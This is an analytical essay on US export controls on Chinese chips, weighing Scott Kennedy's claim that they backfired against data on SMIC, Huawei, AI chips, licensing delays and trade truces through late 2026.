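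The truce is still in force. On 9 November 2026, the day before it was due to expire, China extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the terms, which include waivers for certain critical minerals and a continued pause in measures against 11 American firms on China's "unreliable entities" list and 16 on its export control list. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule to the same date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved and that the two leaders expected to meet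 again in Miami in December.

The truce does not protect America's allies. China imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026, and its rare earth shipments there fell by 78 per cent over the first two months.

### Does "backfired" fit?

However strongly China reacted, the controls backfired only if they left the United States worse off, by its own aims, than it would have been without them. Kennedy was more cautious about this in a CSIS commentary from the same season as the *Foreign Affairs* essay. He wrote that China's choice of industries, its spending and its companies' willingness to take part were "in part" a reaction to American measures, that controls on advanced chips might work for several years, and that China might "possibly" end up advancing faster in some areas.

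Kennedy's own history of China's electric car industry gives little reason to count its success as part of the backlash, although the essay's title, which refers to Chinese technology in general, could suggest otherwise. China turned its car policy towards electric vehicles in the mid-2000s, largely under the influence of Wan Gang, a science minister who had worked as an engineer at Audi. CSIS estimates that the state spent at least $231 billion on the sector up to 2023, including over $60 billion before 2018. Private carmakers such as BYD had entered the market despite rules meant to keep them out, and technology companies such as Xiaomi followed.

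That account involves an American company, Tesla, but not American pressure. Beijing let Tesla open a wholly owned subsidiary in Shanghai, partly to push Chinese carmakers to improve and partly to develop local parts suppliers. The October controls did not target Chinese brands' cars, whose share of the domestic market rose from 37.2 per cent in 2015 to 64.8 per cent in the first nine months of 2025.

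Kennedy's comparison of industries also counts against the claim that the controls backfired. He finds that China has advanced more easily in industries where foreign firms share technology, such as pharmaceuticals, than in those where they guard it, such as chips. He writes that the export controls created "much higher hurdles" for Chinese chipmakers. The controls may well have made China try harder, but they backfired in chips only if the extra effort outweighs those hurdles.

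## How far the controls have held China back, and what Kennedy recommends

Kennedy thinks the hurdles created by the controls have so far outweighed China's extra effort. In *The Power of Innovation*, he classes advanced chips as a "disruptive failure", meaning Chinese firms still trail the leaders, but their efforts and other governments' responses unsettle the whole industry.

### The four-part scheme

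Kennedy sorts Chinese industries by whether their firms innovate and gain ground on foreign rivals, and by whether those firms fit into the existing global industry or disrupt it. Disruption can come from subsidies that let Chinese firms undercut their rivals, or from a new technology that replaces the old way of doing business.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforming** | Pharmaceuticals, mobile phones, medical equipment | Commercial aircraft, advanced machine tools |
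| **Disruptive** | Electric vehicles, solar, telecommunications equipment | Advanced semiconductors |

Among the industries Kennedy compares, advanced chips are the only one in which China has failed and the rest of the industry has still been harmed. COMAC's airliners are also a failure, but they haven't hurt Boeing or Airbus. In chips, Kennedy sees two kinds of harm. Governments worried about national security have competed with one another in spending and restrictions, which has redirected supply chains, investment and talent. China has also undercut foreign prices in some products and is building so many fabs for legacy chips (28 nanometres and above) that a glut like the one in solar panels could follow.

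The first kind of harm includes the American controls, so "disruptive" describes Washington's conduct as well as Beijing's.

### The evidence for "failure"

Kennedy takes his main figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm, and from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American lobby group.

| Measure | China | Leader | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of foundry revenue, mid-2025 | SMIC, 6% | TSMC, 71% | Counterpoint, October 2025 |
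| Yield (share of chips on a wafer that work) | SMIC, reportedly 20–40% | TSMC, 90% | None given |
| Share of chip sales by company headquarters | 4.5% | United States, 50.4% | SIA, May 2025 |
| Research spending as a share of sales | 9.2% | United States, 17.7% | SIA, July 2025 |

TSMC is the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips. SMIC ranks third, behind TSMC and Samsung, and analysts put it two to three generations behind TSMC. The Counterpoint chart seems to show SMIC at 5 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, down from 6 per cent in the previous quarters, so Kennedy's figure may be slightly out of date.

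The yields are the least well-supported numbers in the table, because Kennedy gives no source for them and doesn't say which chips or processes he is comparing. If they are even roughly right, though, they make a large difference to the cost of each working chip. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips. At TSMC's yield of 90 per cent, each working chip would cost about $111. At SMIC's, it would cost $250 if the yield were 40 per cent and $500 if it were 20 per cent. SMIC would therefore pay between 2.25 and 4.5 times as much as TSMC for each working chip, even if its wafers cost no more.

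The Chinese government can cover that cost with subsidies, but it can't easily make up the lost output. To get as many working chips as TSMC, SMIC would have to process 2.25 to 4.5 times as many wafers, and the controls limit the machines it can buy.

The sales figures can also mislead because they credit a chip to the country where the seller is headquartered, so a chip that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan counts as American. China looks much stronger in an SIA breakdown of value added in 2024, with 28 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing and 27 per cent of wafer fabrication, much of it in legacy chips. But it has only 5 per cent of chipmaking equipment, against 41 per cent for the United States, and 2 per cent of design software and licensed designs, against 66 per cent.

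The research figures show why Kennedy doubts that China will catch up soon. American chip companies sell about eleven times as much as Chinese ones and spend almost twice as large a share of their revenue on research. If both SIA figures cover roughly the same firms, the American companies spend over twenty times as much on research. This excludes Chinese state research funding, which is large, but Kennedy's account of the Big Fund gives little reason to think the state spends as effectively as the companies do.

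### Memory and AI chips

Chinese memory makers fit poorly with Kennedy's definition of failure, under which firms in a failing sector do not gain ground on foreign competitors. Yangtze Memory (YMTC) can make NAND with more than 232 layers, although the October 2022 rules restricted equipment for any Chinese fab making NAND with 128 layers or more. Kennedy says this brings YMTC "somewhat closer" to Samsung and SK Hynix, the Korean leaders, and that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has made similar progress in DRAM.

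In July 2026, CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan ($9.8 billion) and became China's largest listed company, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS also warns that China's lack of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, may hamper further progress.

AI chips fit the label much better. Nvidia holds over 90 per cent of the world market by Kennedy's count. Huawei's Ascend chips, the most serious Chinese rival, have less computing power than Nvidia's, and so do those of Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, which made about 100,000 chips in 2025. Cambricon has a chip that can run AI models but isn't useful for training them. None of these designers can use TSMC, so they compete for the limited capacity of SMIC and other Chinese fabs. Kennedy expects this "zero-sum fight" to continue well into the future.

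Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Kennedy cites in a note, is more optimistic about China. He wrote in November 2025 that the shortage would last until Huawei's own fabs began producing, possibly within 12 to 18 months.

### How China can advance and fall further behind

Kennedy credits US pressure with speeding up China's chip industry, but he thinks the gap may still widen because Nvidia will probably improve faster than its Chinese rivals. For example, if a Chinese company doubles the power of its best AI chip while Nvidia triples the power of its own, the Chinese chip will be better than before but further behind Nvidia's.

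Neither measure shows what effect the controls had, because that depends on how good Chinese chips would be if SMIC had been free to buy any machine and Chinese AI companies had been free to keep buying from Nvidia. Kennedy accepts that the restrictions appear to have slowed China's progress in computing power in the short run, but he worries that in the long run Chinese substitutes could become adequate without ever being the best.

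Kennedy had already argued in a May 2023 CSIS blog post, *Pursuing Strategic Competition*, that denying technology to a rival can make sense where the United States has a clear lead and followers find it hard to catch up, as in chips. In electric cars, where Chinese firms were near parity in technology and ahead in sales, he thought denial would mostly cut Americans off from the world's leading companies. Even in chips, he saw lost sales and a stronger motive for China to innovate as drawbacks. He never argued that chip controls were wrong in principle, though the title "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired" could suggest that he did.

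Kennedy's latest summary is milder than "failure". *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts*, published in April 2026, describes "quite mixed results" in chips and calls it highly unlikely that China will dominate the industry, "let alone" become entirely self-reliant. That is a safe prediction, but China can defeat the purpose of the controls without doing either, as long as it has enough good chips for its army and its AI companies.

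### The gap in late 2026

Kennedy wrote that SMIC would be unable to go below 7 nanometres without the most advanced lithography machines, and SMIC's newest process, N+3, mostly supports him. SMIC uses N+3 to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a teardown that puts the process in the 7-nanometre class. SMIC now packs transistors more densely, but the chip is still significantly less efficient than its global peers.

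Huawei is looking for ways around the limit. According to *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026), the company's next phone chip would use a design that shortens the distance signals travel inside the circuit, which should raise performance without finer transistors. In September Huawei said its new phone chip had no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That claim is weak evidence of self-reliance, because a chip without American components can still come from a fab full of foreign machines.

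Huawei's output is harder to dismiss. The company says it has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. US sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC, which used to make its chips, but it is again selling chips of its own design in large numbers. These chips go into phones and other devices, though, which need far less computing power than an AI data centre.

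SMIC is also thriving as a business. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China. The company said demand for AI-related chips had beaten its expectations, but the examples it gave were power, specialty memory and controller chips. These go into AI equipment but are not the processors that train models, so SMIC can have record revenue while remaining generations behind TSMC.

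DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) argues that China trails at the cutting edge but that its "good-enough" chips are spreading quickly through the world economy. Kennedy would agree with most of this, since he thinks the controls pushed Chinese firms towards legacy chips and so hurt Western competitors in that market. He and DW disagree about which part of the industry matters more. The cutting edge matters more for AI, but mostly not for cars and appliances.

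China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Kennedy already counted China as a peer in AI in March 2026. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones in early December, and that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

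Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which the 2023 update did not restrict, so we can't conclude that Chinese chips are good enough for AI. Since 19 November 2026 Washington has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Business Times article citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

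### The case for strict controls

Moonshot's reported forecast is the best recent evidence for people who want strict controls. They argue that a company needs large numbers of chips to train a leading model and serve it to customers. China's supply depends on how many wafers its fabs can process and how many chips on each wafer work. The controls limit the machines they can use, and low yields mean that many of the chips the fabs produce don't work. Chinese engineers can find methods that use less computing power, but American companies can use the same methods on more chips.

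Supporters can also say that the controls have never had a proper test. Chinese firms stockpiled chipmaking machines while Dutch and Japanese rules were still pending, and then rented Nvidia chips abroad. The United States later eased its own controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and on trade in mid-range chips and equipment, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 summit. If China stayed within months of the American leaders with these advantages, supporters would expect a larger gap without them.

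This argument seems strong for the next few years and weaker after that. Moonshot's forecast is about suddenly losing foreign computing power, before Chinese chipmakers have had time to replace it. Moonshot also has an interest in the decision, since saying it will suffer might persuade Washington to relent, though it might equally persuade Washington that the rule works. Kennedy worries that substitutes will become adequate later, and nobody has data on that period yet.

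### What the controls cost American firms

Critics reply that the controls will weaken the United States' own future lead. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, by other researchers at the centre, finds that the controls have significantly limited China's access to equipment, but that China is also reducing American firms' market share and therefore the revenue they need for research. At the SIA's average rate of research spending, a company that loses $1 billion in sales has about $177 million less for research, unless it cuts something else. But Nvidia still dominates its market after four years of controls, so the damage to American innovation is so far more a risk than an established fact.

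Delays in licensing add a cost that has little to do with how strict the rules are. The April 2026 commentary by Kennedy and three co-authors reports a CSIS survey of chip and information technology companies, carried out that March:

- 56 per cent said licence reviews took more than 180 days on average, and 33 per cent said they had waited over 300 days;
- 54 per cent had lost business because of the delays;
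- 62 per cent reported damage to relations with existing customers, 58 per cent had lost customers to foreign competitors, and 42 per cent had more than $10 million in exports held up.

The last three figures may cover only the companies that had lost business, since otherwise more companies would have lost customers than had lost any business. Companies with a grievance were probably also more likely to respond. Even so, half a year is long enough for a customer to find another supplier. The survey is at least as good an argument for hiring more licensing officers as for narrowing the controls, because a faster office could enforce the same rules with less harm.

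### Cost-benefit tests and calibrated coupling

In his October 2024 CSIS commentary, Kennedy wrote that it may be hard to disagree with most individual American measures, but that their combined effect needed careful evaluation. He asked Washington to decide which outcomes it would accept, publish a cost-benefit analysis of its whole approach and of each new measure, and tell the public more about the threat. He did not propose abolishing the controls, and he allowed that such a review might reaffirm current policy.

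Besides lost sales, the harms Kennedy had in mind include a wider break between the US and Chinese economies than anyone planned, a slower move to clean energy, and the collapse of the trade-law principle that national security exceptions should be rare. These are hard to compare with a military risk, and Kennedy doesn't explain how an official should do it.

By 2026 Kennedy was calling the strategy he prefers "calibrated coupling", a term he credits to George Gilboy of MIT. Under it, the United States would adjust the extent and nature of its ties with China by sector and risk, instead of cutting them generally. He compares two basketball games that America wins by two points, one 8–6 and the other 80–78. He prefers the high-scoring win, because a country should care about how far its technology advances as well as about its lead. By that reasoning, a control that slows both countries may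 be bad policy even if it preserves America's lead.

For most chips, Kennedy recommends continuing sales that don't directly help China's military. He expects these sales to delay China's switch to domestic substitutes, earning American companies revenue and keeping China dependent on them for longer. He doesn't think this requires trusting China, because Washington could inspect buyers' sites, trace chips with digital watermarks, and monitor supply chains in detail. Where no such safeguard is good enough, he accepts that the two sides should reduce their ties.

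Events in 2025 exposed a weakness in this plan. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was in America's interest to keep China "addicted" to US technology. Chinese officials took offence and, according to a news report Kennedy cites, told technology companies to stop ordering the chip. Kennedy says the remark made officials push domestic alternatives harder, and that earlier American restrictions had left room for those alternatives. Both points are fair, but they suggest that Beijing may now refuse the dependence that calibrated coupling relies on.

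Kennedy says the Trump administration's later decision to allow sales of some advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to China could fit his approach if the conditions are strict enough. He doesn't endorse the decision, though, and sees no consistent strategy behind it.

### What he would keep and what he would change

Kennedy would keep controls that protect America's military advantages and stop dangerous buyers from getting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. He and his three co-authors call controls agreed among several countries "vital" for stopping Iran from rebuilding its weapons production. He sees no strong basis for challenging individual names on the Entity List, since officials usually rely on classified information. But he would merge the list with the Pentagon's and Treasury's separate lists of Chinese companies, or put all three under one body.

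Kennedy would re-examine the limits on particular technologies, including the October controls. The limits have moved several times as the cutting edge advanced, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just below them, and as China's own abilities improved. He also wants Washington to reconsider the foreign direct product rule, because it angers allies and gives other governments an excuse to claim the same power. But he doesn't say which chips or machines he would release, so readers can't tell how much he would change the October controls.

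Allies are essential to Kennedy's plan because China can often buy from them what America refuses to sell. Officials from several European and Asian partners told him that they share American worries about Chinese technology but oppose a strategy based only on cutting ties. Some said they wanted to remain "indispensable" to China as suppliers. An American plan that asks them to give up that position and offers nothing in return is unlikely to last.

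The April 2026 commentary adds that Washington must stop trading export controls for economic concessions. The law allows the controls only for national security and foreign policy purposes, and allies who have accepted losses to support them now have reason to fear that Washington will drop the controls in its next deal with Beijing. The four authors say the bargaining has already kept the United States from using the controls, because after the talks in South Korea in autumn 2025 it effectively paused all those that might affect China. The data centre rule of November 2026 shows that the pause was not permanent.

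They want the two governments to keep talking about export controls. They suggest negotiating general limits on how each side uses them, such as standards for adding goods and companies to the lists, ways to check who ends up with a product, and how far each country's rules should reach abroad.

### Whether careful review is too slow

One objection is that AI chips change every year, while cost-benefit studies and talks with allies take time. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for controls on dual-use goods, takes three years on average to agree on a new or revised control. Russia is a member and can block any proposal.

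Kennedy and his co-authors accept that Wassenaar is too slow and propose smaller groups of like-minded countries, which could agree on controls and adjust them faster. The United States and some allies began doing this in 2024 with controls known as "Wassenaar Minus One". A small group is quicker mainly because it leaves out the countries most likely to object. But a group that controls chipmaking equipment has to include the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies have the most to lose.

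Washington hasn't been especially fast when acting alone, either. It needed a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800, and four years to restrict rented computing power. Better analysis in 2022 might have caught both problems before the rules came out.

That doesn't help when a new chip is about to ship. The Commerce Department can already send companies "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement at short notice, and it could use them to hold up sales of such a chip while it studies the costs. Kennedy and his co-authors mention these letters only to criticise their use in 2025 against design software and ethane, where the aim was to gain bargaining power. If the letters were used for a security risk and had a fixed end date, they would give his approach most of the speed his critics want.
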